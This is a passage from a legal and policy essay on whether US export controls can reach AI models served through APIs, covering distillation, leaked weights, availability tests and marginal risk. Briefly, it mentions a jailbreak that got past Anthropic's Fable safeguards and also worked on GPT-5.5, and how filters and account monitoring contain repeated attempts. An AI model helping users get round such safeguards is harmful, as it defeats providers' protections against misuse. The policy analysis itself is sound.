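The withdrawal a week later left the court with no order to strike down. Judges often dismiss such cases as moot, and according to one account, Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules ended that way. Legion could answer that Kessler's remark shows the government may well issue such an order again. The legal question was still open when the order ended.

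### Whether an answer releases the model

The fullest argument against the order is in the Harvard Law Review essay. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay concludes that the model has therefore not been released to that person, and that Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

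According to the essay, Commerce would probably reply that customers can use the answers for distillation. The essay compares this to object code, which is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of laborious reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release of source code, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make providing an answer a release of the model.

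This analogy is useful only for foreigners who are in the United States. Sending object code abroad is an ordinary export, no matter how hard the program is to reverse-engineer. For a user in Brazil, Anthropic would do better to rely on the 2014 opinion, under which no software leaves the country.

Mayer Brown adds a difficulty that applies to both kinds of user. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter treated the two models as technology but did not name any item that they were required for. (The definition does include the word "models" among its examples, but it has done so since at least 1996, and nobody then had chatbots in mind.)

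### How much distillation transfers

The argument from distillation is stronger if a customer can get most of a model's ability out of its answers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained a much smaller open model, with 32 billion weights, on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. The small model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1.

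DeepSeek also trained a small model of the same size without R1's answers, by having it practise on problems much as R1 had. That model scored only 47 per cent, so the examples from R1 closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between what the small model could learn by itself and what R1 could do.

An outsider working through an API would probably do worse than DeepSeek, which was distilling its own model and had the full text of its reasoning. Developers of closed models often hide or summarise that text. Mathematics is also a favourable case because a program can check the final answers and discard the wrong ones. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a large piece of software takes many more steps, and a result in mathematics is weak evidence of how well that skill transfers.

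Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign labs have extracted abilities from its models by systematically querying them. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation, but the DeepSeek result makes it believable.

Even so, distillation does not produce a copy. DeepSeek's small model had its own weights, and most of its knowledge came from its original training. An adversary needs a good model to start with and a great many answers to train it on. A customer who asks Fable to improve a cover letter receives far too little text for that. The distillation argument might support a licence for customers who collect answers in bulk, but the June order applied to every foreign user from the first question.

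BIS dealt with distillation more narrowly in 2025. Under its counting rule, training a new model on a closed model's answers could push the new model over the licensing threshold, but BIS did not treat selling those answers as an export of the closed model.

### Answers that are themselves controlled

Commerce could also argue that some of a model's answers are exports, whether or not the model itself is released. The answers reach the user, and some may contain controlled technology. If a chatbot explains to someone in Russia how to make a controlled radar part, the explanation could be an export even though the model stays in Virginia.

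Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers, because its definitions depend on what the information is useful for, not on who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about military equipment, and each model gave information in at least one category that the munitions rules would probably control. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, so its test shows that models can produce plausible technical detail of the controlled kind, but not that the detail would work.

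According to the article, the company that runs the model is the exporter because it decides who can use it. The 2009 opinion, which seems to conflict with this, concerned a cloud provider that supplied only computing power. Its customers brought the data and chose the programs, and the provider was not responsible for exporting their results. A chatbot's developer also supplies the technical content. The 2014 opinion also did not rule out an export of technology.

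This theory would support a much narrower order than the one Anthropic received, requiring a licence only for answers that contain controlled technology. Most questions to a chatbot have nothing to do with the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been aiming at the models' offensive hacking output, but the letter named the two models and did not mention any particular kind of answer.

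A narrow rule would also be difficult to obey. A chatbot has to answer in seconds, but an expert can take hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled. The decision also depends on the reader's nationality and location, and a chatbot's users can lie about both.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill was still pending when Commerce withdrew the Anthropic order on 30 June.

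The bill's sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. American rules stopped Chinese companies from importing advanced chips but generally let them rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said BIS had no authority to require a licence for such rentals.

The bill's wording is much broader than that. It covers a foreign person's access to any item under American export jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location, if the Commerce Secretary finds that using the item could pose a serious risk. A closed model's weights on an American server are under that jurisdiction even though they no longer have an entry on the control list. A French student in Boston who used a model hosted in Virginia could need a licence, as could someone in Paris. Published weights are outside the EAR, so the bill would probably not cover a hosted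 copy of an open-weight model.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this power today. The 369 members who voted for it would have had little reason to grant an authority that the government already had. This argument is fair but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt, and courts give limited weight to bills that have not become law. The three cloud opinions are better evidence, since BIS wrote them and still had them on its website in June.

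### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS's November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies restricts remote use by requiring a licence for the chips, so BIS did not have to call remote use an export.

BIS had used this method before. The 2009 opinion mentions a licence exception for computers that barred nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using the exported machines, even remotely. BIS conceded that the condition made little sense in cloud computing, where a customer's work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which one a particular person is using.

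The new rule avoids that problem by measuring the total computing power a data centre supplies. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit for Chinese companies and others from countries under US arms embargoes is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A customer below the limit could run a large model for many users, but could not train one of the largest models in a useful time.

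BIS also counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several connected buildings. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS says it will consider each application on its merits.

The rule seems to leave out data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap. The rule also doesn't mention API access to models, but it does cover "indirect" access to computing power. A Chinese company that bought enormous numbers of answers from a data centre in Ireland might therefore have to check whether this counts as indirect access.

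### Whether access for everyone publishes a model

A developer might hope that offering its model to the whole world would count as publishing it and so take it outside the EAR, as the Harvard Law Review essay suggests for Anthropic.

That is hard to reconcile with the essay's main argument. If a customer who asks the model a question has not received the model, neither have a hundred million such customers. Similarly, a library that answers anyone's questions by telephone but keeps its books locked away has not published the books.

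Anthropic could still argue in the alternative that API access does not release the model, but that if Commerce insists it does, Anthropic has released the model to everyone. This would be awkward for Commerce, because its theory would imply that each new chatbot became public on the day it launched. But Commerce could reply that publication requires people to be able to pass the model on, which API customers still cannot do, and that developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. API access alone is therefore unlikely to count as publishing a model on either theory.

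Whether a chatbot's answers are public is a separate question from whether the model is. Just Security points out that an answer is written for one person, so it is not published merely because anyone could have asked the same question. A passage the chatbot repeats from a public textbook was already public, but if it combines scattered facts into a new design for a radar part, the design may be controlled until someone posts it publicly.

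The mass-market test gives a similar result. The Cryptography Note concerns products that users install, and an API customer installs nothing, although the developer sells access as a retailer would, electronically and at a published price, to nearly anyone. If the service exports nothing, the developer does not need an exemption for it. The developer might want an exemption for the weights so that it could put them on servers abroad, but it has not offered the weights to the public.

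### What an adversary still lacks

The legal definitions do not determine whether a control is worth having. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that people abroad can use a hosted model's capability while its weights stay in its home country. For some foreign users, only the capability matters.

| What a foreign user wants | What an API provides | What the weights would add |
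|---|---|---|
| Help with a few technical problems | Most of it, if the provider does not refuse | No refusals and no record of the questions |
| Material for training a rival model | Answers, until the provider notices | The finished model, with no need for distillation |
| A version without safeguards | Only what a jailbreak allows | The ability to train the safeguards away |
| A model for a military network with no internet connection | Nothing | Everything, given enough hardware |

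The case for counting API access as availability is strongest for a user with a few technical problems to solve. If two American companies sell equally capable models to everyone, requiring a licence for one of them just sends foreign customers to the other. The same argument was made about encryption sold in shops. The R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer. This is similar to having a friend buy the encryption program.

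Anthropic made this argument in its own defence, saying that other public models could find the same flaws. The R Street Institute says the jailbreak also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict. If so, the order did little to keep hackers from getting help finding those flaws. Fable may still be capable of more harm than GPT-5.5, because finding a few minor flaws doesn't show the most a model can do.

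The biggest difference between API access and retail sale is that API access can be withdrawn. Nobody could have recalled a 128-bit browser after a million people had downloaded it, but Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in an evening. The government could have ordered OpenAI to do the same. Access through an American company's servers lasts only as long as the company and the government allow it, so a foreign army would be unwise to rely on it in a war. But the shutdown could not take back answers people had already received, including any working exploits or material for distillation.

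A provider can also change a hosted model after release. Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and sent those requests to an older model, according to the Free Press Journal. Every customer got the new filter at once, whereas someone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using the old version.

The filter is imperfect. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. But the provider can see the repeated attempts and close the account. Identifying the person is harder. The R Street Institute notes that users typically register with little more than an e-mail address, and that anyone can disguise their location with commercial software. Monitoring is therefore better at detecting suspicious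 behaviour than at excluding users of a particular nationality.

Because of these differences, wide API access should not exempt a model's weights from control. Someone who can already use a closed model through an API still has good reasons to steal it, since the weights come without filters, usage records or a way for the provider to cut off access. BIS's 2025 argument that nobody would bother to steal the weaker closed models therefore does not apply here.

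Counting API access would also have made the 2025 exemption almost unlimited. The best public chatbot would have set the floating threshold, so the weights of every closed model no better than that, including the chatbot's own, could have been exported freely. The control would have stopped covering a leading closed model's weights on the day the model launched, instead of about two months later, and would have applied only to models that developers had not yet offered to the public.

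A control on API access is different, because a rival's API can substitute for the restricted one. The American government can restrict all American providers together if it accepts the burden on their customers, but it cannot order a Chinese company to switch off a hosted model. If a comparable foreign service is open to everyone, a licence requirement for American APIs keeps very little from foreign users, even if the foreign company never releases its weights.

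## Incentives to leak models or release them early

If a control ends once an item is available, anyone who makes the item available can end the control. Publishing a model's weights under section 734.7 of the EAR removes only those weights from the regulations. But under the floating threshold in Note 2 of the 2025 rule, a single company, foreign government or disgruntled employee could also have freed other companies' closed models from control by publishing one very good model.

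The threshold was meant to free only models weaker than the one a developer gave away, but because Note 2 counted training operations, a developer could have used it to free a stronger one. Suppose a developer's private methods are twice as efficient as anything published, and it has trained an older model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a newer, better one with 3.5 × 10²⁶. Other people, using published methods, would need 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match the older model. If the developer publishes the older model's weights and keeps its methods secret, the threshold rises to at least 4 × 10²⁶, and the newer model no longer needs a licence.

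### PGP and RC4

People released controlled encryption worldwide several times in the 1990s. In June 1991 someone posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an e-mail encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, to the discussion network USENET. Zimmermann's lawyer wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that Zimmermann had not uploaded it himself and had meant it only for Americans. Measures to keep PGP inside the United States failed, and MIT's measures also failed when it later distributed a newer version.

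Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. *News Release* (Dubois 1996) suggested several possible reasons, including that Zimmermann might not have broken the law and that the government might have feared a ruling that posting a program on an American site was not an export. Dubois also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. The prosecutor likewise told the Washington Post that there was "no change in law", according to a mailing-list post, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh 1996). People all over the world could use PGP by then, but an American company still needed a licence to export a program like it.

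RC4 was one of two secret RSA Data Security algorithms covered by the 1992 deal on 40-bit exports. In September 1994, someone anonymously posted code for it on the internet. According to *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat* (King, 1994), RSA's president called the posting a misappropriation of the company's property and said the FBI and the Customs Service were investigating. He also said existing products were still secure because an eavesdropper who knew the algorithm would also need the key.

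The magazine piece reposted as *DDJ article on RC4* (1994) reported that the dispute had faded by December. In *Re: legal status of RC4*, McLellan (2000) knew of no lawsuit against anyone for using RC4 without a licence from RSA, although hundreds of commercial products used it without one. McLellan, a consultant to RSA, had little reason to play down the company's legal defences.

The posting destroyed RSA's trade secret but did not change the export rules. Products with long RC4 keys still needed licences. Years later, when RSA's Australian company wanted to sell a toolkit containing RC4, the toolkit's programmer had to satisfy Australian and American export officials that his version came entirely from non-American sources, even though anyone could download the code.

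The PGP and RC4 leaks suggest that leakers may go unpunished. Prosecutors charged nobody over PGP, and whoever posted RC4 stayed anonymous. But neither leak is good evidence that an availability test would encourage leaks, because neither could have ended an export control.

### Source code exported as books

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the difference between paper and disk in 1994. He asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code. Officials replied in less than three weeks that the book was outside their jurisdiction. Karn then sent them a diskette with the same code, and they ruled the diskette a munition.

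Karn argued that the code was already in the public domain. The U.S. State Department (1995) replied that the public-domain exemption covered technical data, meaning know-how, while the diskette held working software, so publication could not exempt it. In an earlier letter, the U.S. State Department (1994) had also refused to remove the diskette from the munitions list, partly because of the code's "strategic level", but did not explain why a diskette was more strategic than a book.

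Karn sued, but in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Richey (1996) held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing what the government put on the munitions list. He also rejected Karn's constitutional claims.

Other people used the print exemption to get PGP out of the country. *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book* (1995) describes an early attempt at the University of Bremen. The MIT Press book's foreword warned that exporting it might be illegal, but foreign booksellers sold it anyway.

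A much larger export followed in 1997. According to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*, PGP's source code now filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, which activists took to Norway to scan. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) reports that the proofread code appeared on a University of Oslo website that August. A Dutch site already had the code, but nobody had claimed that that earlier export was legal.

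The activists said that Zimmermann and his company, PGP, Inc., had no part in the project. But Hoffman (2020), who worked for the company, writes in *The History of Code is Free Speech* that its lawyers helped plan the book as a way around the controls. He packed a box of copies and gave it to an activist to ship. Commerce Department officials questioned one of the lawyers, but told him two weeks later that selling a book was not illegal.

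General restrictions on exporting encryption with long keys lasted until January 2000, so Hoffman's claim that the PGP book ended export controls on cryptography is too strong. The Bureau of Export Administration had already exempted printed source code in December 1996. The book gave foreigners a legally exported copy of PGP, but it did not lift the controls on the program that PGP, Inc. sold or on anyone else's.

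Nobody is likely to repeat this with model weights. Even a 16-gigabyte model, small enough to run on a good home computer, would fill more than 5 million pages at one printed character per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing the files, and within weeks programmers were running the smaller models on laptops.

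The leak did not change any model's export status, because the control list had no entry for weights. It would not have done so under the 2025 rule either. Meta trained the largest model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ operations by BIS's formula, less than a hundredth of the licensing threshold.

Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly that July, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The leak may have made an open release easier to accept, but Meta had other reasons to want developers to use its models, and the timing alone does not show that the leak caused the release.

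LLaMA was also easier to leak than a leading closed model would be now. Meta had sent copies to many outside researchers, any one of whom could share the files. When a developer keeps its weights on its own servers, fewer people can leak them, although those weights are worth much more to a thief than LLaMA's were.

### Whether a leak counts as publication

Section 734.7 does not specify who must make material available to the public, or whether the owner must agree. The 2025 rule borrowed the definition without adding a consent requirement. BIS listed "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" among the people who could use closed models, so theft alone did not make a model open. BIS did not discuss a thief who posts the weights publicly.

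One reading is that leaked weights are published, because they are on a public website, the leaker has attached no conditions, and anyone can copy them. This reading suits a rule concerned with what the public can get. The other reading is that the owner's restrictions still apply, because a leaker cannot waive someone else's terms. If a developer's ban on redistribution can stop its weights from counting as published, it would be odd for a thief to be able to override that ban.

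The choice between these readings affects everyone who handles the files later. The EAR forbid knowingly dealing in an illegally exported item, but only if the item is subject to the EAR. If the weights count as published, an American company can use them without breaking this rule. Even the leaker may not have broken an export rule by posting them, since the exclusion can cover an export that makes the material public, though the leaker could still go to prison for theft. If the weights don't count as published, a company that knowingly shares a copy with a foreign colleague may be violating the EAR, even though the colleague could download the same file at home.

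The State Department tried to settle a similar question for military technology in June 2015. It proposed to state expressly that technical data and software released without government authorisation were not in the public domain. People who knew the release was unauthorised would also have needed permission to pass the material on. The department said this clarified what its rules already required. Critics saw it as a requirement to get permission before speaking. The department adopted other parts of the proposal in 2016, but not this one.

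The best-known dispute over such a release began in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The State Department told the group to take them down, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times and copied them to other sites. The group sued in 2015. The next year a federal appeals court refused, two to one, to let it post its files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that anything the group posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever, so the government would have no remedy if it later won.

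In a 2018 settlement, the government agreed to let the group publish, but several states persuaded a federal judge to block this. In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's list. Under section 734.7 of that department's rules, machine-ready gun files stay under export controls even after someone posts them. Hoffman, who had helped run a website that shared such files, complained that a new court order had delayed even this change. Another appeals court lifted that order in 2021.

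Those rulings mostly decided other questions, so they did not establish whether an unauthorised posting puts material in the public domain. The later Commerce rule applies to gun files regardless of who posted them, so the question does not arise there. Without a similar provision for weights, lawyers could argue either side.

### What one developer gains by opening a model

A developer deciding whether to open an older model has to compare the sales it would lose with the licence costs it would save on its closed models. The figures here are invented, but they illustrate why the developer may hesitate.

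Suppose five American developers each spend $60 million a year on export licensing for their closed weights, including applications, delays and extra security. One of them could free all five from the licensing requirement by releasing the weights of an older model. But that developer would lose $200 million in sales over the next year, because customers would run the older model themselves or buy access to it from cheaper hosts.

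The developer would save $60 million and lose $200 million, so it keeps the model closed. But the five companies together would save $300 million, which is $100 million more than the release would cost. If *L* is the lost revenue, *s* is each company's saving and *n* is the number of companies, this problem arises whenever:

*s* < *L* < *n* × *s*

Each company then hopes that one of the others will open a model. The five could each put $40 million into a fund to compensate whichever one does, and all would end up $20 million better off. But competitors who agree on when to give away a product may attract antitrust scrutiny. A developer with far more servers abroad than its rivals would open the model alone if its own saving were $250 million.

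Time also helps, because old models lose customers. Suppose that the revenue at stake halves every six months:

| Age of the model | Sales lost over the next year | Saving for its developer | Saving for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $200 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| 6 months | $100 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| 12 months | $50 million | $60 million | $300 million |

The group would gain from a release on the first day, but the developer would wait about ten and a half months. An availability test might therefore result in some earlier releases without leading anyone to give away a new model.

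Even this probably overstates the incentive. The best open models have recently been about three to five months behind the best closed ones. If a foreign developer would raise the threshold in three months anyway, an American developer that acts first saves three months of licence costs, or $15 million. On these figures, its older model would have to be more than 22 months old for an open release to be profitable. By then much better open models would exist, so the release would not raise the threshold.

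### Foreign developers, governments and thieves

A Chinese company that already gives its weights away would not have to give up anything more to free its American competitors from licensing, but it has no reason to want to. Licences would make it harder for American developers to install their models in data centres abroad, which helps their foreign rivals. If the company considered the American threshold at all, it might prefer to release slightly weaker models so that its competitors still needed licences.

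A foreign government might see an advantage in raising the threshold below which American models are exempt from export controls. Once a closed American model became exempt, its developer could store the weights in less secure foreign data centres, where spies might steal them more easily. A government could even sponsor an open model that was excellent on average but poor at hacking, then wait for American models that were better at hacking to become exempt. This is possible but roundabout, because the government would give its own model to everyone and still have to carry out the theft. The more likely problem is that a foreign company opens a model for ordinary business reasons and unintentionally ends American controls.

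A state that stole the best American weights would have good reason to keep them to itself, since a public release would give its enemies the same model. An employee who believed that everyone should have the model would want to release it, and would not bear the lost sales. If leaks counted towards the threshold, that employee's leak could raise the threshold above nearly every closed model on the market. BIS worried in 2025 that a single diversion would be hard to contain because weights are so easy to copy. Under Note 2, one leak could also have removed the licence requirement from models that had not leaked.

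### Four possible repairs

A government could count only lawful releases when it sets the threshold, so that a thief or an angry employee couldn't lift the controls on other companies' models by leaking one. But foreigners would still have the leaked weights. BIS's argument that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model holds equally well when the better model is a stolen copy. The government would be making exporters apply for licences even though the requirement kept very little from foreigners.

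Officials would also have to decide which releases were lawful. A foreign company might distil its model partly from an American one, in breach of the American company's terms, and then publish it as its own country's law allows. Officials might need months to find out how the company trained the model, and they might never find out.

A waiting period would be simpler. If the exemption began 90 days after a release, officials would have time to check whether the model's publisher had exaggerated its abilities. A developer that opened a model to save $60 million in the first year would save only $45 million. But a delay would not affect a foreign developer that never cared about the saving, and foreigners could use the open model from the first day. With open models so close behind, many closed models would no longer be the ones their developers most wanted to export by the time they became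 exempt three months later.

The government could instead require an agency to find that a model is actually available before any control ends, much as the 1979 Act did for foreign goods. The agency could discount a suspicious release and check for dangerous skills that an average score doesn't reveal. But this process would be slower and would give officials a great deal of discretion. In Karn's case, officials relied on a "strategic level" they did not explain, and a judge held that he could not review their decision. An AI developer could face the same treatment unless the law required reasons and allowed an appeal. Officials also have little reason to hurry if they will be blamed for ending controls on a dangerous model but not for answering slowly.

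Finally, the government could control all models above a certain level of capability, no matter who else had them, so that a leak or a foreign release would not end the controls. President Clinton's 1996 order did something similar for encryption.

For years, foreigners could freely download PGP, which was stronger than the encryption most American companies could freely sell them. A capability ceiling on AI models would have the same effect once an open model passed it, and pressure to raise the ceiling would grow with every release. Officials would also need a reliable measure of capability to set it. Still, of the four repairs, only a ceiling protects the most dangerous models against both leaks and foreign releases. It does the least commercial harm while it remains well above any publicly available model.

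### Commercial motives and the June 2026 releases

A sceptic could reply that this overstates the importance of export licences, because developers mostly open models for commercial reasons. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that the country whose models others build on will collect the commercial returns and gain influence over technical standards. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and developers had made more than 200,000 new models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The article concedes that downloads are not revenue, but a company hoping to become the standard supplier expects to gain much more than it would save by avoiding a few months of licence costs.

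Meta released Llama 2's weights eighteen months before the 2025 rule existed, which supports the sceptic. The rule provides no evidence either way, because BIS never enforced it and no developer had licence costs to avoid.

This reply is persuasive about American developers that might release models openly to escape export controls, but less reassuring about leaks and foreign releases, which would raise a floating threshold regardless of motive.

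Several companies and governments launched models just after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that permits almost any use. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana also launched Fugu Ultra, advertising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", but Graylin and Rosenwasser do not say whether its weights were open.

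They write that none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, which a company can change overnight, but it is much less plausible for the models. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day and presumably had it nearly ready before the order. Demand for open models was also growing long before June. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

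These releases also could not have earned anyone an exemption, because the order made no allowance for comparable open models. If the order did influence the releases, the most likely reason is that foreign customers had just seen how quickly they could lose access to an American model and were looking for one that nobody could switch off.

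## What classifying by availability assumes and gives up

A government that frees an item from control because people can already get it, or something equally good, relies on five premises:

1. A control on something obtainable elsewhere denies an adversary nothing.
2. The control still costs domestic sellers and lawful users.
3. Further copies of an available item add little harm.
4. Officials can tell when two items are equivalent.
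5. The country can bear the harm if officials free an item by mistake.

If an export control keeps nothing from adversaries and prevents little other harm, almost any burden it imposes is a reason to drop it. But officials can act on that reasoning only if they can tell which items it applies to, and if the country can survive their mistakes.

### Whether the control denies anything

In the 1990s, American encryption controls did little to stop determined adversaries, who could buy strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States. But most people did not look for it, so officials could fairly say that strong encryption was not necessarily in use just because people could get it. The best reply was that the few people who interested an intelligence agency had the most reason to look for it.

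The premise is stronger for model weights than for encryption in one respect. Encrypted communication works only if both parties have compatible software, so a foreign product with few users was a poor substitute for a popular American one. People can use a model regardless of which models others use, and a programmer who loses access to one can often switch to another in an afternoon.

Hardware requirements weaken the case for exempting a closed model whose abilities an open model already matches. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for open releases by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, points out that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Suppose a closed American model matches Kimi K3.1 Pro on every test but is a tenth of the size. A test that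 compares only abilities would exempt it, yet a thief could run it on far cheaper machines. That would matter little to a state with its own data centres, but it might matter to a criminal gang, whose alternative is to rent the open model from a hosting company that could monitor its use.

So officials have to say which adversary they mean. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* makes the same distinction, arguing that a state like China may already have powerful closed models while smaller groups rely more on open ones. Anthropic goes further, saying that whether authoritarian governments' models have open weights is irrelevant to its concern about those governments. It suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but its point is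 sound and raises a problem for an availability test. If the Chinese army already had such a model, requiring a licence for an equivalent American one would deny that army nothing. Officials would still keep the control because they would find no public equivalent, but it would be useful only against everyone else.

### What the control costs

Encryption controls cost American companies sales because foreign customers wanted to buy the controlled product itself. But most customers of a closed AI model never receive the weights. A licence requirement on closed weights therefore does not affect most sales, and mainly limits where the developer can put its servers.

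R Street's *Model Panic* gives a much larger estimate of the damage, based on the 18 days when the June 2026 order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. It argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and showed customers that the US government had a kill switch. That is good evidence about cutting off API access, but weak evidence about licensing weights.

Export controls would harm open weights most, because a developer cannot publish a file and also choose who receives it. Just Security argues that controls would force developers to check their customers' identities, which would destroy the core of open access. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. An industry letter, Microsoft's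 *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), cites the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and underlies systems that the US military uses.

Some of the loss would be to security. Tse and colleagues note that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for software flaws and respond to attacks, instead of depending on a few closed providers. A supporter of controls can accept this and still reply that lost sales and slower research are small beside a catastrophe, but that argument holds only if the controls would prevent the catastrophe.

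### Marginal risk

Once a file is on the internet, one more copy gives hardly anyone a new ability. But an exemption for closed models lifts controls on a different file from the one already public, and two models with equal scores may have different strengths. If each model finds 60 per cent of the flaws in a program, and their misses are independent, an attacker who runs both finds 84 per cent.

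Encryption never fitted this premise well either. Each new user of strong encryption put more traffic beyond the reach of interception, so the harm, as the NSA saw it, grew with the number of copies. By 2002 the government had decided to accept that harm for mass-market products.

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds to what existing tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk and tried them on two kinds of misuse.

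| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting acquaintances and public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools, and one good flaw is enough | Photoshop and face-swapping tools existed, and one bot had made over 100,000 images of women |
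| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Social media platforms can remove the images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models fine-tuned on particular people had caused clear harm |
| Ease of defending | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Misuse of models already released will continue |

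They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second.

The images show that a new tool can do harm even when a comparable older one exists. Skilled people could already fake photographs, but a shared, fine-tuned model let people without the skill do it. Price and convenience matter as much as whether the ability exists somewhere when the harm comes from many ordinary people, but officials can reasonably give more weight to what an expert could already do when it comes from a few expert groups.

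The conclusion about software flaws has not held up well, because it dates from February 2024, long before open models like Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits. Kapoor and colleagues had recognized that it assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that this assumption could fail. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had left out part of the analysis, so those studies could not by themselves show that open models had made things worse.

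The US government used the same idea five months later. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, wrote *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden's executive order on AI had required. NTIA took its task to be deciding what to do about wide availability specifically, as distinct from the risks of AI in general. The report's chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA recommended against restrictions at that time. It wanted the government to monitor the risks and act on what it found, if necessary by limiting access to models. NTIA conceded that its report offered relatively little insight into future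 releases.

That case for openness is conditional, and a government could use the same marginal-risk assessment to reach the opposite conclusion about a later model. The assessment must also begin with a finding that something similar exists, which the Cryptography Note does not require.

A model's classification then depends on what officials compare it with. Tse and colleagues compare open releases with the best closed models. Under their approach, a release that exceeds those models warrants the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring, one that equals them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only lighter measures. But an open model that equals a closed one may add a lot of risk, because the closed model's provider can refuse requests and close accounts. Tse and colleagues allow for this by arguing that an open model should cross a danger threshold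 at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Kapoor and colleagues, however, warn against assuming that a closed provider's safeguards work.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their six steps do not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and do not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. An availability test does not cover unforeseen dangers either, but it partly avoids the problem of weighing benefits against risks, since the government has already decided that the benefits of trade justify a small added risk.

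### A series of small steps

Suppose officials allow any release that raises the risk by no more than 5 per cent over what is already available, and developers make one release a month that raises it by the full 5 per cent. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so after three years the risk is nearly six times its starting level (1.05³⁶), although every release complied with the rule.

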